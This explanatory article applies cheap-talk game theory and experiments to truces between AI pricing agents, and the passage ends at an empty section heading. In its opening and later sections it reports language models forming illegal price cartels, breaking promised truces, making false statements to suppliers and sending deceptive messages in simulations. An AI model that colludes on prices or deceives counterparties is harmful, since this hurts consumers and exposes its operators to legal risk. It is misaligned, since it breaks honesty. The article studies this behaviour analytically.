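# When unenforceable messages between AI agents can produce credible truces

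## Truces, promises and messages that cost nothing

A truce is an arrangement in which each side holds back from an action that would benefit it in the short run, on condition that the other side does too. Armies make truces, as do shops in a price war, and AI agents can now make them as well. Suppose two companies sell the same canned drinks on the same street, and each lets a language-model agent set its prices. Such an agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that has a goal and can send messages and take actions. After a month of undercutting, one agent emails the other and offers to keep its cola at $2 if the other does the same. The other agrees. No court would enforce the deal, since price-fixing between competitors is illegal in most countries, and either agent can drop its price to $1.90 the next morning. When to believe such a message is an old question in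 game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

Something similar has already happened in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which models run rival vending machines for a simulated year. In games reported in the news in August 2026, Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic competed against GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the models could email one another under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT two and Kimi one. These are counts rather than rates, so Opus 5 may have broken more truces partly because it made more. It proposed or joined price cartels in all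 six of its games, according to *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) by Andon Labs, the company that runs the simulation.

Companies' AI agents already meet, but so far more often as buyer and seller than as rivals. In 2021, the shipping company Maersk deployed agents from the startup Pactum to negotiate freight contracts with its carriers, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly. Using agents on both sides is newer. In *The Two-Sided Agentic Market in Enterprise Procurement*, Holland (2026) counted 74 purchasing events in December 2025 in which a supplier's agent bid to a buyer's agent, and 1,420 in July 2026, about 8% of that month's events on the platform. Holland runs Keelvar, which sells the platform, and the supplier agents he counted calculate bids from rules the supplier coded in advance, so they don't exchange promises. In retail, Bichler, Hierhager and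 colleagues (2026) note in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that AI vendors now offer blueprints for merchant agents that connect to a seller's pricing system and prepare price changes for a person to approve. On December 4, 2026, Venkit, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Meet*, still placed a personal assistant that haggles with three car dealers' agents in the "near future". Rival sellers' agents that settle prices by email without supervision are therefore still mostly confined to laboratories, though companies can already buy most of the components.

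The emails in such a scene are cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send, bind nobody, and can't be checked by a third party such as a court. They can be very blunt. In a simulated auction in *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a seller running on the model DeepSeek R1 proposed a minimum price one dollar above its cost and added, "Avoid undercutting. Align for mutual gain." An announcement is an agent's public statement of what it will do, such as "my cola stays at $2 tomorrow". A breach is an action that departs from what the agent announced or agreed to. An agent's break rate is the share of its decisions in which its action differs from its announcement.

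None of these terms describes motive. An agent that cuts its price after a truce may have lied from the start, changed its mind when the payoffs shifted, or lost the record of the deal. Andon Labs had to make a similar distinction when it judged what its models told suppliers. Models often misremember prices, so the company counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's written reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose.

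### How a language model makes a promise

A language model takes in text, called its context, and produces more text. Each such pass is a call. An agent is a long series of calls linked by ordinary software, which collects the output, sends emails, changes prices and assembles the context for the next call. When an agent emails a promise to hold its price, one call produces the promise and a later call produces the price. The software that posts the price does not check it against the promise. Only two things connect the promise to the price. The first is whatever trace of the promise is still in the context when the model sets the price. The second is the set of dispositions that training has left in the model, which make some continuations of that context more likely than others.

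An agent can retain very little of a message it has received. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports experiments in which language models run four competing firms. Every period, each model receives the same fixed instructions, a table of the last 20 periods, and two notes it wrote one period earlier, a plan and an "insight" of at most 40 words each. It answers with a price and two new notes. Anything older than 20 periods reaches the model only through these notes. The firms cannot write to one another. If they could exchange messages once, in the first period, a promise to hold the price would survive to the thirtieth only if the model had copied it through 29 successive sets of notes, each limited to 80 words that also had to hold everything else the model wanted to keep.

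In other designs, what an agent says is less directly connected to what it does. In one set-up that Bichler and colleagues tested, the model acts only once every 25 periods, and it outputs a probability for each possible price instead of a single price. Software then draws the prices for the next 25 periods from those probabilities. An agent of this kind could breach a truce by chance, in a period when the model wasn't called.

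The same experiments give some evidence that these details affect restraint. Agents that saw the raw price history, including rivals' prices, and named one price each period kept prices above the competitive level when they played against copies of themselves. Agents that saw summaries of their own profits and gave probabilities instead of a single price drifted down towards the competitive level. The two designs differ in several ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of memory, but it does show that knowing which model an agent runs on is not enough to predict whether it will show restraint.

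Dispositions are harder to see, but they differ between models and even between versions of one model. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5, the successor to the model that joined cartels in every game, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times in the same simulation and never took part. It also faced different rivals, so training may not account for the whole change. Refusing to make a truce is not the same as keeping one. In the same tests, GPT-6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, kept selling stock that it had promised to pull.

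### One round of the Prisoner's Dilemma

Game theorists usually set dispositions aside at first and ask what a promise is worth between players who care only about their own payoffs. The standard case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, though both prefer joint restraint to joint cheating. Call the two agents A and B. Each chooses, without seeing the other's choice, either to hold back (keep the price at $2) or to attack (undercut). In each cell A's payoff comes first:

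| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A attacks** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent that attacks alone earns 5, because it takes customers from a rival that has kept its price up. The rival earns nothing. If both hold back, each earns 3, and if both attack, the price war leaves each with 1.

Now let A send a message before they choose: "I will hold back if you do." Suppose B then thinks that A will hold back with probability *p*. B can expect 3*p* from holding back and 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, from attacking. Attacking is therefore better by 1 + *p*. The message can change only *p*, and B should attack whatever the value of *p*. A more convincing promise increases B's gain from attacking, from 1 if B is certain that A is lying to 2 if B trusts A completely.

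A can make the same calculation about B, so both attack and both get 1, whatever either of them has said. This is the game's only equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. The "if you do" in A's message does not help, because neither agent can see the other's move before making its own. Taking turns would not help either, because if A went first and visibly held back, B would get 3 by holding back and 5 by attacking.

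Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, the standard short guide to the subject, reach the same result for two colleagues who promise each other to work hard on a joint project. But in experiments with moderate stakes, many players behave as though they want to cooperate if the other does, so they care about more than the money in the payoff table. The argument is guaranteed to hold only for a single round with no enforcement and nothing at stake outside the table. Further rounds, a reluctance to break one's word, or a contract with a penalty would each change the payoffs, but the result changes only if the reward for attacking a trusting partner falls by more than 2.

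The Stag Hunt looks similar, but talk can make a difference in it. Two hunters, Artemis and Calliope in Farrell and Rabin's telling, each choose between hunting a stag and hunting rabbits. If both hunt the stag they get 9 each, and if both hunt rabbits they get 7 each. If they split, the one hunting rabbits gets 8 and the one hunting the stag gets 0. Joint restraint (nobody runs off after rabbits) is an equilibrium, since a hunter who expects the other to hunt the stag gets 9 by joining and only 8 by hunting rabbits. Both hunting rabbits is also an equilibrium, and hunting the stag is risky. If Calliope thinks Artemis will hunt the stag with probability *p*, the stag is worth 9*p* to her and rabbits are worth 7 + *p*, so she should hunt the stag only if *p* is above 7/8. A message that raises *p* from one half to nine tenths therefore changes what she should do, whereas in the Prisoner's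 Dilemma even certainty that the other player will cooperate would not.

### When everyone ignores the messages

A message that could be useful may still have no effect. Suppose B sets its price the same way whatever A's emails contain. Then A gains nothing by choosing its words carefully, and may as well send noise, or the same promise every week regardless of its plans. If A's emails have no connection with its prices, B is right to ignore them. Neither agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour, so this is an equilibrium, which game theorists call the babbling equilibrium.

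A babbling equilibrium exists in every game to which players add cheap talk. To see why, suppose the players follow an equilibrium of the game without messages, whatever they hear. Senders gain nothing by changing their messages because nobody responds to them, and listeners gain nothing by responding because the messages carry no information. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the result is the same price war as before. In the Stag Hunt, both hunters may chase rabbits, or both may hunt the stag out of habit, but their messages don't affect the outcome in either case.

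Farrell and Rabin give an example in which messages can be ignored even though nobody has a reason to lie. A company, Rayco, wants to give Sally a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low, and Sally wants the same. Rayco gains 1 from correctly placing a high-ability Sally, 3 from correctly placing a low-ability Sally, and 0 from a mismatch. It thinks the two cases are equally likely. If it ignores what she says, the undemanding job is worth 1.5 to Rayco on average and the demanding one 0.5, so it always offers the undemanding job. A high-ability Sally then gets 0, when she would have got 2 if Rayco had believed her. Ignoring her is still an equilibrium: "it is always consistent with rationality to treat cheap talk as meaningless."

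Farrell and Rabin think it absurd to predict that people will treat messages as noise. People who share a language start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to think that. They may disbelieve "my ability is high", but they don't ignore it. Much of this should carry over to language-model agents, which share English with one another and with us and can easily understand an offer to hold cola at $2. Deciding whether to believe the offer is harder.

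Farrell and Rabin reject two popular views of this problem. One is that talk is never credible, because a message that costs nothing gives the speaker no reason to tell the truth. They think this view misunderstands the word "cheap". The message itself doesn't change anyone's payoff, but the listener's response does. A speaker whose interests are close enough to the listener's will therefore be hurt by the mistake a lie causes, as Sally would be if she lied and ended up in the wrong job.

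Players who can talk do not always reach an efficient outcome, one where nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, self-interested players cannot reach the outcome that gives them 3 each, even if they talk first. Talk can also fail when good equilibria are available, because the players may want different ones. In Farrell and Rabin's example, a couple would rather spend the evening together than apart, but one prefers the opera and the other a prize fight. If each announces a favourite, the announcements don't help them coordinate. Two pricing agents could get stuck in the same way if both wanted a truce but one, with lower costs, wanted a price floor of $2 and the other wanted $2.20.

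Farrell and Rabin judge each message individually instead of replacing the views they reject with a general rule. They ask whether the message is self-committing, meaning that the sender would have a reason to carry it out if the listener believed it, and whether it is self-signalling, meaning that the sender would want it believed only if it were true. A's promise to hold back in the single round above is neither.

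## Messages believed because of the sender's own incentives

Sally's claim that her ability is high passes Farrell and Rabin's test for a self-signalling message, because she wants the demanding job only if she can do it well. The test does not depend on her character, so even a liar would pass if her interests matched Rayco's.

Suppose the jobs change slightly, so that the demanding one pays better and Rayco can't easily monitor how well Sally does it. She now prefers that job whatever her ability, so she will claim high ability either way. Rayco learns nothing from the claim and goes back to offering everyone the undemanding job. A high-ability Sally loses out despite telling the truth, because a low-ability Sally would have said the same thing. An agent that sincerely offers a truce has this problem whenever an insincere agent would make the same offer.

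### Vague messages when interests partly differ

When interests overlap only in part, as they often do, vague messages can stay informative where precise ones cannot. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel derived this result in 1982, and Crawford (1998) summarises it in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*.

Suppose, for example, that Sally's ability is a number from 0 to 100, that Rayco considers every value equally likely, and that Sally wants Rayco to think the number is 10 points higher than it is. Rayco can't trust a precise figure from her, because she would add 10 if Rayco took it at face value and 20 if Rayco subtracted 10.

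Suppose Rayco takes anything Sally says to mean either "low", below 30, or "high", above 30. It then assumes her ability is in the middle of that range, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". If Sally's ability is 25, she wants Rayco to believe it is 35. Saying "low" makes Rayco's estimate 20 points lower than she wants, and saying "high" makes it 30 points higher, so she says "low", which is true. Her only possible exaggeration is too large to benefit her. The dividing line has to be at 30 because a Sally with exactly that ability wants Rayco to believe 40, which is 25 points from either estimate.

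How much detail she can convey depends on how far she wants to exaggerate. If she wanted to add only 2 points, Rayco could distinguish up to five ranges. If she wanted to add 25 or more, no division into ranges would work and only babbling would remain. Complete precision is possible only when the two sides want exactly the same thing. Similarly, suppose an agent tells a rival about its costs while they haggle over a price floor. If the agent wants to exaggerate only a little, the rival may learn something from "my costs are high" but nothing from "my costs are $1.37 a can."

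### Statements about what the sender will do

A truce offer is about a future action rather than a fact, so the sender can change her mind after sending it. Farrell and Rabin therefore add a second test. In their example, Susan and Roberto want to have dinner together, and Susan announces that she is going to Eatery 2. Her message is self-signalling, because she would gain nothing by sending Roberto to a restaurant where she won't be. It is also self-committing, because once she thinks Roberto believes her, she expects him at Eatery 2 and so has a reason to go there. Farrell and Rabin expect listeners to believe a message that passes both tests.

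An announced action is self-committing when it belongs to an equilibrium, that is, when it is the sender's best reply to the listener's best reply. A promise to hold back in a single Prisoner's Dilemma fails this test, and a promise to hunt the stag passes it. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that passing it is not enough. His example is the hunt with Artemis and Calliope. In the terms of a truce, hunting the stag is holding back and chasing rabbits is attacking:

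| | Calliope holds back | Calliope attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis holds back** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis attacks** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Suppose Artemis has already decided to attack. She gets 8 if Calliope holds back and 7 if Calliope attacks, so she still wants Calliope to hold back and will announce restraint to persuade her. If Artemis has decided to hold back, she will make the same announcement, because she gets 9 if Calliope also holds back and 0 if Calliope attacks. The message is therefore self-committing but not self-signalling. Calliope could already see from the payoffs that Artemis wants her to hold back, and the message gives her no evidence of what Artemis will do.

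Calliope should hold back only if she is more than 7/8 sure that Artemis will too. Suppose that 60 of every 100 players in Artemis's position intend to hold back and 40 intend to attack. If all 100 announce restraint, Calliope is still only 60% sure, so she should attack. For her to believe the announcement enough to hold back, at least 32 of the 40 attackers would have to admit their plans. Then 68 players would announce restraint, and 60 of them, or 88%, would mean it. But each of the 32 would lose a point by being honest if Calliope acted on what she heard.

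*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) recounts that Joseph Farrell had already replied to this argument in 1988. Farrell accepted it for a sender who chooses her move and then her message, but thought matters "rather unclear" if she speaks first. Suppose Artemis is undecided when she announces restraint. If she then expects Calliope to believe her and hold back, she has a reason to keep her word, because she gets 9 by holding back and only 8 by attacking. If she expects disbelief, she should attack, so either trust or distrust can prove justified in this game. Charness concludes that both positions are internally consistent.

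It is not always clear whether a language-model agent speaks or decides first. The call that writes the offer comes before the call that sets the price, but the model may have settled on a plan even earlier and kept it in its notes. If a plan to undercut is already in the context when the model writes its offer, Aumann's objection applies in full.

Farrell and Rabin apply the same reasoning to two firms that share a market. One proposes that both cut their output, and that each return to ordinary competition if the other cheats. If the firms care enough about future profits, the plan is an equilibrium and the proposal is self-committing. But a firm that means to cheat would make the same proposal, because one period of its rival's restraint raises its profit even if competition then resumes. An email offering to hold cola at $2 has this weakness. The offer would be self-signalling if cheating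 led to an outcome sufficiently worse than the original competition, because a cheat would then regret having made the deal. Farrell and Rabin think this may be true in practice. They also suspect that such offers can help firms collude even when they are not self-signalling, which is one reason to support laws against them.

### Fear of a partner who would attack anyway

So far we have assumed that each side knows the other's payoffs. In a real truce, one side may worry that the other would attack even a partner who was certain to hold back. Even a few such attackers can ruin a truce that almost everyone wants.

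Suppose 5% of agents always attack. Another 10% are nervous and hold back only if they are at least 96% sure the other side will too. The remaining 85% have Aumann's payoffs and need to be 87.5% sure. Because 5% always attack, the nervous agents can be at most 95% sure, so they attack as well. The remaining agents then have at most an 85% chance of meeting an agent that holds back, which is below the 87.5% they need. Every agent therefore attacks, although 95% would have preferred joint restraint.

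In *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström analysed this kind of chain reaction between two countries, each deciding whether to acquire new weapons. Neither knows how keen the other is to arm. Under some conditions, an arms race is certain if the two cannot talk, even though each would very probably prefer that neither armed. With cheap talk, there is also an equilibrium in which an arms race is very unlikely, provided that countries that would arm in any case are rare enough. The babbling equilibrium still exists, so talks do not guarantee peace.

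### What people do

Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross published an early test with people in 1992. In their game, joint restraint gave each player 1,000 points, a player who held back alone got nothing, and an attacker got 800 whatever the other player did. Holding back therefore made sense for anyone more than 80% sure that the other player would too. Aumann's objection doesn't apply to this game, because an attacker gains nothing by misleading a partner. Charness reports that in the last 11 of the 22 rounds, no pair achieved joint restraint without messages, 53% did when one player could announce a move, and 90% did when both could.

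Whether a second announcement helps depends on the game. Farrell and Rabin mention an earlier experiment by the same four researchers, with a game like the choice between the opera and the prize fight, in which players coordinated much less well with two-way messages than with one-way messages. The two announcements can conflict in that kind of game. In a Stag Hunt, each player mainly needs reassurance, and a second announcement provides more of it.

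*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) tested Aumann's objection directly. It compared the 1992 game with a version in which an attacker got 900 against a partner who held back and 700 against one who attacked. This change raises the confidence a player needs that the partner will hold back only from 80% to 87.5%, but an attacker now gains 200 points if a lie persuades the partner to hold back. Each of the 160 participants at the University of Manchester played one of the two games for ten rounds, with a different partner each time. In half the sessions, both players first completed the sentence "I intend to choose" on a computer.

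Participants announced restraint about as often in both games, 86% of the time in the 1992 game and 81% in Aumann's, but they kept to it far less often in Aumann's. When both players announced restraint, both kept to it on 137 of 148 occasions in the 1992 game and on 32 of 130 in Aumann's. Among all players who announced restraint, 13% broke their word in the 1992 game and 55% did in Aumann's. Most of those who broke their word in the 1992 game were responding to a partner who had announced an attack, compared with only about a quarter in Aumann's game.

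Even so, talk had some effect where Aumann expected none. Players held back in 42% of their choices with messages and 19% without them. But some players believed promises that their partners then broke. One player held back while the other attacked in 47% of pairs with messages, compared with 27% without.

Clark and colleagues also tried a third game, in which a player who attacked did better if the partner attacked too, so nobody had a reason to lie. Players mostly kept their agreements, but they announced restraint less than half the time. Credible messages allow a truce only if both sides want one enough to propose it, and many players used theirs to agree on joint attack instead, which gave each player 900 points and was less risky than trying for 1,000 through joint restraint. Clark and colleagues suspect that the extra 100 points were too few to tempt them.

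Charness found talk much more effective. His 252 participants in Barcelona, most of them students, played ten rounds with randomly chosen partners. One player in each pair marked a slip reading "I intend to play" A or B, and the experimenters passed it to the other player. All his Stag Hunts gave an attacker a reason to lie, as Aumann's does, and he varied the payoff for holding back alone so that the required confidence was 2/3, 5/6 or 7/8. Senders announced restraint 95% of the time and kept their word in 94% of those cases. The required confidence made little difference. Both players held back in 86% of pairs, compared with 16% without messages.

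Charness then tested Farrell's reply by making senders record their move before they wrote the message. The payoffs were the same, and 82% of senders still announced restraint, but only 57% of those who did had chosen it. Joint restraint fell to 38%. In two of the six groups of players, nearly everyone held back, in two nearly everyone ended up attacking, and two remained mixed. In Charness's strictest statistical test, these results did not differ significantly from play without messages.

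| Experiment | Does a lie pay? | Who announces | Joint restraint without talk | With talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | No | One player | 0% | 53% |
| Cooper and colleagues | No | Both players | 0% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues | No | Both players | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues | Yes | Both players | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness | Yes | One player, before choosing | 16% | 86% |
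| Charness | Yes | One player, after choosing | 16% | 38% |

Payoffs do not explain the gap between 18.5% and 86%. When Charness repeated his procedure with the payoffs from Clark and colleagues' version of Aumann's game, both players held back in 84% of pairs. He suggests that simultaneous announcements may be harder to interpret than a single one, that a handwritten slip may be more convincing than a message on a screen, or that students in Barcelona may have expected more of one another than students in Manchester did. He could not decide between these explanations. Holding back is the better choice only if the other player is likely to do the same, so small differences in what people expect can have large effects.

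Senders usually broke handwritten promises of restraint when attacking earned them more. Charness ran a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same handwritten slips, in which attacking a partner who held back earned 120 points and joint restraint earned 90 each. Senders announced restraint 79% of the time. Only 7 of the 71 who did so kept their word, about 10% (Charness's text gives 12%, which does not match his table). The partners were rightly sceptical, and nearly all attacked.

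*Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2000) compared the effect of announcements with that of seeing a partner's previous move against somebody else. Students in Pittsburgh played ten rounds of each game, with a new partner every round. In a Stag Hunt where senders gained nothing by lying, players held back 61% of the time with no information, 84% with one-way announcements and 76% when one player in each pair could see the other's last move. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the figures were 22%, 40% and 40%. Announcements therefore worked better than information about past behaviour only where the sender had no reason to lie.

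Neither of Farrell and Rabin's tests predicts that announcements would help in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A dislike of lying may explain some of the increase. The temptation to attack was also smaller, because attacking a partner who held back earned 80 points instead of 70, a gain of 10 compared with 30 in Charness's version.

### What language models do

Madmoun and Lahlou (2026), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had language models play a four-player Stag Hunt. If all four held back, each got 10 points. If any attacked, those who held back got nothing. An attacker got 3 points whatever the others did, so, as in the 1992 game, it had no reason to mislead them. Cooperation rose from 0% to 48.3% when each model could broadcast a single word before choosing.

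Holding back in this game requires a better than 30% chance that all three other players will do the same. If their choices are independent, that means a chance of about 67% for each player. Without messages, the models never reached this threshold, even though it is lower than 7/8.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Another version of the paper, *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), reports 96.7% cooperation with messages, twice the other version's figure, and neither abstract explains the difference. The two versions may have counted the same successes against different totals, such as 29 out of 30 and 29 out of 60, but this is only a guess from the arithmetic.

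The wording of the instructions may also have contributed to the increase. In the game without messages, the instructions asked each model to think about the risk that coordination would fail. In the game with messages, the instructions for choosing a word told each model to send one that would help it coordinate with the others. The instructions for choosing a move then asked whether the words signalled an intent to cooperate or were a trick. The two games therefore differed in their instructions as well as in whether the models could send messages.

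The messages fit Farrell and Rabin's view that players start from the ordinary meaning of words. In rounds where the models cooperated, 73% of the messages were "stag". Words such as "together" and "cooperate" worked less well, and the 2025 version attributes this to the fact that they don't name an action. This suggests that "I will charge $2 tomorrow" would be more useful to pricing agents than "let's work together".

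The 2025 version also reports a more striking result with three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview. They played a game in which each player could put tokens into a common pot and later pay to punish others. Cooperation was 0% without messages and 100% with them. But the experimenters multiplied the pot by four and split it equally among four players, so each model got back every token it put in. The messages helped the models coordinate, but didn't have to overcome any incentive to keep the tokens.

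### When some of the messages are false

El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, repeated the four-player Stag Hunt with liars in the group. They ran 720 trials of five rounds each, using models from six families, most of them released in 2024. The liars were one or two players controlled by a short script instead of a language model. The script broadcast "stag" every time and then attacked.

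Without a liar, all four players held back in 77% of rounds. With one liar the figure was 0%, but the rules guarantee that, since a single attack spoils the hunt, so the other three models' choices are more informative. They held back in 98% of their first-round choices, but the rate dropped to 43% after one broken promise and was 38% by the fifth round. With two liars, the rate among the other players fell from 100% to 23% after the first round. When a single liar attacked only half the time, at random, the others lost trust more slowly, holding back 97% of the time in the first round, 62% in the second and 48% in the last.

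These liars gained nothing from being believed, because attacking earned them 3 points either way. The experiment therefore measures how models treat a sender whose words have proved false, not how often a model would lie if lying earned it more points, as it does in Aumann's game.

After a broken promise, Mixtral and DeepSeek, two of the original group of four models, nearly always attacked for the rest of the trial, while Qwen and Llama usually kept trying to cooperate. Models that switched to attacking averaged 2.42 points a round, close to the 2.4 that a model gets by losing the first round and attacking in the other four. Those that kept trying to cooperate averaged 0.45. In one trial, after losing four rounds in a row, Qwen took the latest friendly words as a possible sign of "a growing trust among the players" and held back again.

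GPT-4o sometimes attacked in the first round, before anyone had broken a promise. In one case its written reasoning cited differences in how the other players had capitalised "stag" as a possible sign of uncertainty. Some models also behaved differently when El Mir and colleagues changed the size of the group. In groups of four, GPT-4o attacked permanently after a betrayal in all 27 trials that tested it. In groups of five and six, it did so in 10 of 27. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest model in the study, did so in all 17 trials in groups of four and in 8 of 14 in groups of six. A model's record with one set of partners may therefore be a poor guide to how it will respond to another.

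How readily the models believed one another also depended on what their instructions said about the messages. In one set of trials, with no liars, each of the four models could see messages from only two neighbours. All four held back in every round when the instructions didn't mention this limit, but in only 5% of rounds when they did. El Mir and colleagues conclude that the models became suspicious because they were told that something was hidden, not because they had less information.

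That conclusion may be too strong, since the instructions differed in other ways. The version that disclosed the limit also included a direction to consider what unseen players might have said and the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" The version that didn't disclose it also omitted the number of players. But the wording clearly mattered even when everyone could see all the messages, since joint restraint was 70% under the more detailed instructions and 100% under the shorter ones. A company that adds a sentence about caution to its pricing agent's instructions could change which truces the agent believes, even if its rivals' incentives stay the same.

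## Retaliation in repeated play

When two agents run vending machines on the same street day after day, one that undercuts its rival today can expect a response. This makes a promise of restraint somewhat more credible than it would be in a single round, because an agent that attacks today can lose the later benefits of the truce.

### What a cheat loses

Suppose A and B play with the same payoffs as before. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both attack in a price war. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5 and the other gets 0. After each round, they meet again with probability δ, the continuation probability. Both plan to hold back until somebody attacks and then to attack in every later round, which game theorists call "grim trigger".

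On average, the two will play 1 + δ + δ² + …, or 1/(1 − δ), rounds, so keeping the truce is worth 3/(1 − δ) to A. If A attacks now, it gets 5 in this round and 1 in each later round, which comes to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). A should therefore keep its word if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

Dvorak and Fehrler (2018), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, give the general form, δ ≥ g/(1 + g), where g is the one-round gain from cheating divided by the one-round gain from a truce. Here both gains are 2, so g is 1.

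If B notices the attack at once, the condition should be easy to satisfy, since a δ of 1/2 means that the players expect to meet only twice. If B takes *k* rounds to notice, A collects 5 in each of them, and the condition becomes δ^*k* ≥ 1/2. For example, if A sets prices daily and B checks them once a month, δ would have to be at least 0.977.

B must also be willing to retaliate. Once both are attacking, an agent that stops alone gets 0 instead of 1, so each has a reason to continue. But both would gain by agreeing to stop, so the threat of retaliation is less convincing if they can talk.

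The argument fails if A and B know which round is the last. Both will attack in that round, because no retaliation can follow. They then have no future truce to protect in the round before it, so they attack there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In Vending-Bench Arena, an agent that knows the closing date has less to lose by breaking a truce near the end.

### What a message adds

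The condition shows that a truce is possible, but always attacking is an equilibrium too. If B is going to attack in every round whatever happens, A can do no better than attack as well. Suppose δ is 0.8, so that the agents expect to play five rounds, and each chooses one of the two plans at the start. Their expected totals are:

| | B holds back until attacked | B always attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back until attacked** | 15, 15 | 4, 9 |
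| **A always attacks** | 9, 4 | 5, 5 |

Repetition has turned a game in which restraint was always a mistake into a Stag Hunt, where restraint makes sense if each side is confident enough that the other will hold back too. At a δ of 0.8, A should follow the truce plan if it is more than 1/7 sure that B will do the same. At 0.6 the threshold rises to 1/2, and at 0.5 A has to be certain. In laboratory games, people do cooperate more often when they need less confidence, according to the review that Dvorak and Fehrler cite.

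Messages don't change any of the totals in the table, so they can't create the incentive to hold back, but they can let both sides know which plan they are following. An agent that sees its rival charge $2 for a week may conclude that the rival is slow to change its prices. The rival can rule out that explanation by emailing, "I will charge $2 as long as you do, and $1.60 for good if you don't." The agents can also use messages to settle what counts as an attack, for example whether a two-for-one offer breaks the deal.

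Aumann's objection still applies, since an agent that plans to attack gets 9 instead of 5 if its rival believes in the truce. But in this repeated game, the agent can gain the extra 4 only in the first round, because the rival then retaliates. This limits the rival's loss from believing a false message.

### When a breach may be an accident

Retaliation gets harder when actions can misfire. A pricing agent may post $1.20 instead of the $2.10 it intended, or software that draws prices at random may pick a low one. The rival sees a breach in either case. Punishing it permanently would turn one slip into a lasting price war, but forgiving every slip would let a cheat pass off each attack as an accident.

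Dvorak and Fehrler calculated how much this matters in their experimental game, where each choice had a 10% chance of being reversed. If players could see their partners' real choices, permanent retaliation would work with a δ of at least 0.5, and a player would have to be 40% sure that the partner was following the same plan. If players could see only the results, those figures would rise to 0.65 and 76%.

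Repeated play makes it worth saying "I meant to hold back." If players always told the truth about what they had chosen, their partners could forgive accidents and punish only deliberate attacks. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, tested how close people come to this. Their 312 participants in Nottingham played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with a δ of 7/8, or about eight rounds per match. The computer reversed each choice with probability 1/8, so even when both players meant to hold back, at least one move was reversed in 23% of rounds.

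Players learned whether their own choice had been carried out, but saw only their partner's resulting move. In half the sessions, each player also had to send "I chose A" or "I chose B" with every choice. The partner saw the message and the move together, after making their own choice.

In both versions of the game, a player who held back lost 2 points, while the partner gained 4 points in one version and 3 in the other. These payoffs come from the working paper *Communicating Intentions in Noisy Repeated Games* (2016), whose cooperation rates match those in the published article. The two middle rows below come from applying Dvorak and Fehrler's formulas to the payoffs.

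| | Restraint pays well | Restraint pays little |
|---|---|---|
| Points the partner gets | 4 | 3 |
| δ needed if choices are visible | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| δ needed if only results are visible | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| First-round restraint, without and with messages | 47%, 60% | 39%, 28% |
| Restraint over all rounds, without and with messages | 33%, 44% | 25%, 21% |

The actual δ of 0.875 lies between 0.70 and 0.91, so permanent retaliation could support a truce in the first version despite the noise, but in the second only if players could see each other's real choices. Messages raised restraint in the first version and apparently lowered it in the second. Arechar and colleagues tentatively suggest that "I meant to cooperate" isn't credible where no reasonably simple plan makes cooperation worthwhile, and that hearing it may make players more suspicious. The evidence for harm is weaker than the evidence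 for benefit. The fall from 39% to 28% narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, and the fall over all rounds was well short of it.

The first-round increase seems odd because no player had yet received a message from that partner. Players may have been more willing to risk restraint because they expected they could explain an accident later.

Players often used the messages to lie. Messages matched choices 78% of the time in the first version and 68% in the second, and nearly all the false ones came from players who had chosen to attack but said they had meant to hold back. When a player appeared to attack and said this, it was true only 24% of the time in the first version and 8% in the second. About 60% of deliberate attackers admitted it in both versions, so messages were honest more often in the first version because it had fewer attacks.

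Partners gave some weight to the claim that an attack was an accident, but less when the player repeated it. In the first version, when a player held back in one round and attacked in the next, the partner responded with restraint 52% of the time if the player claimed an accident and 29% if the player admitted the attack. If the player claimed an accident two rounds in a row, the partner showed restraint 16% of the time. This seems a sensible way to treat a claim that is usually false, since two accidents in a row are much less likely than one.

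A language model's excuse is also weaker because the model call that explains yesterday's price may have no record of what the earlier call was supposed to do, whereas a person usually knows which button they meant to press. The agent could then report an accident that never happened without lying. A rival would have more reason to believe the excuse if the agent could show a record of its intended price, made before it posted the actual one.

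### Talking before every round

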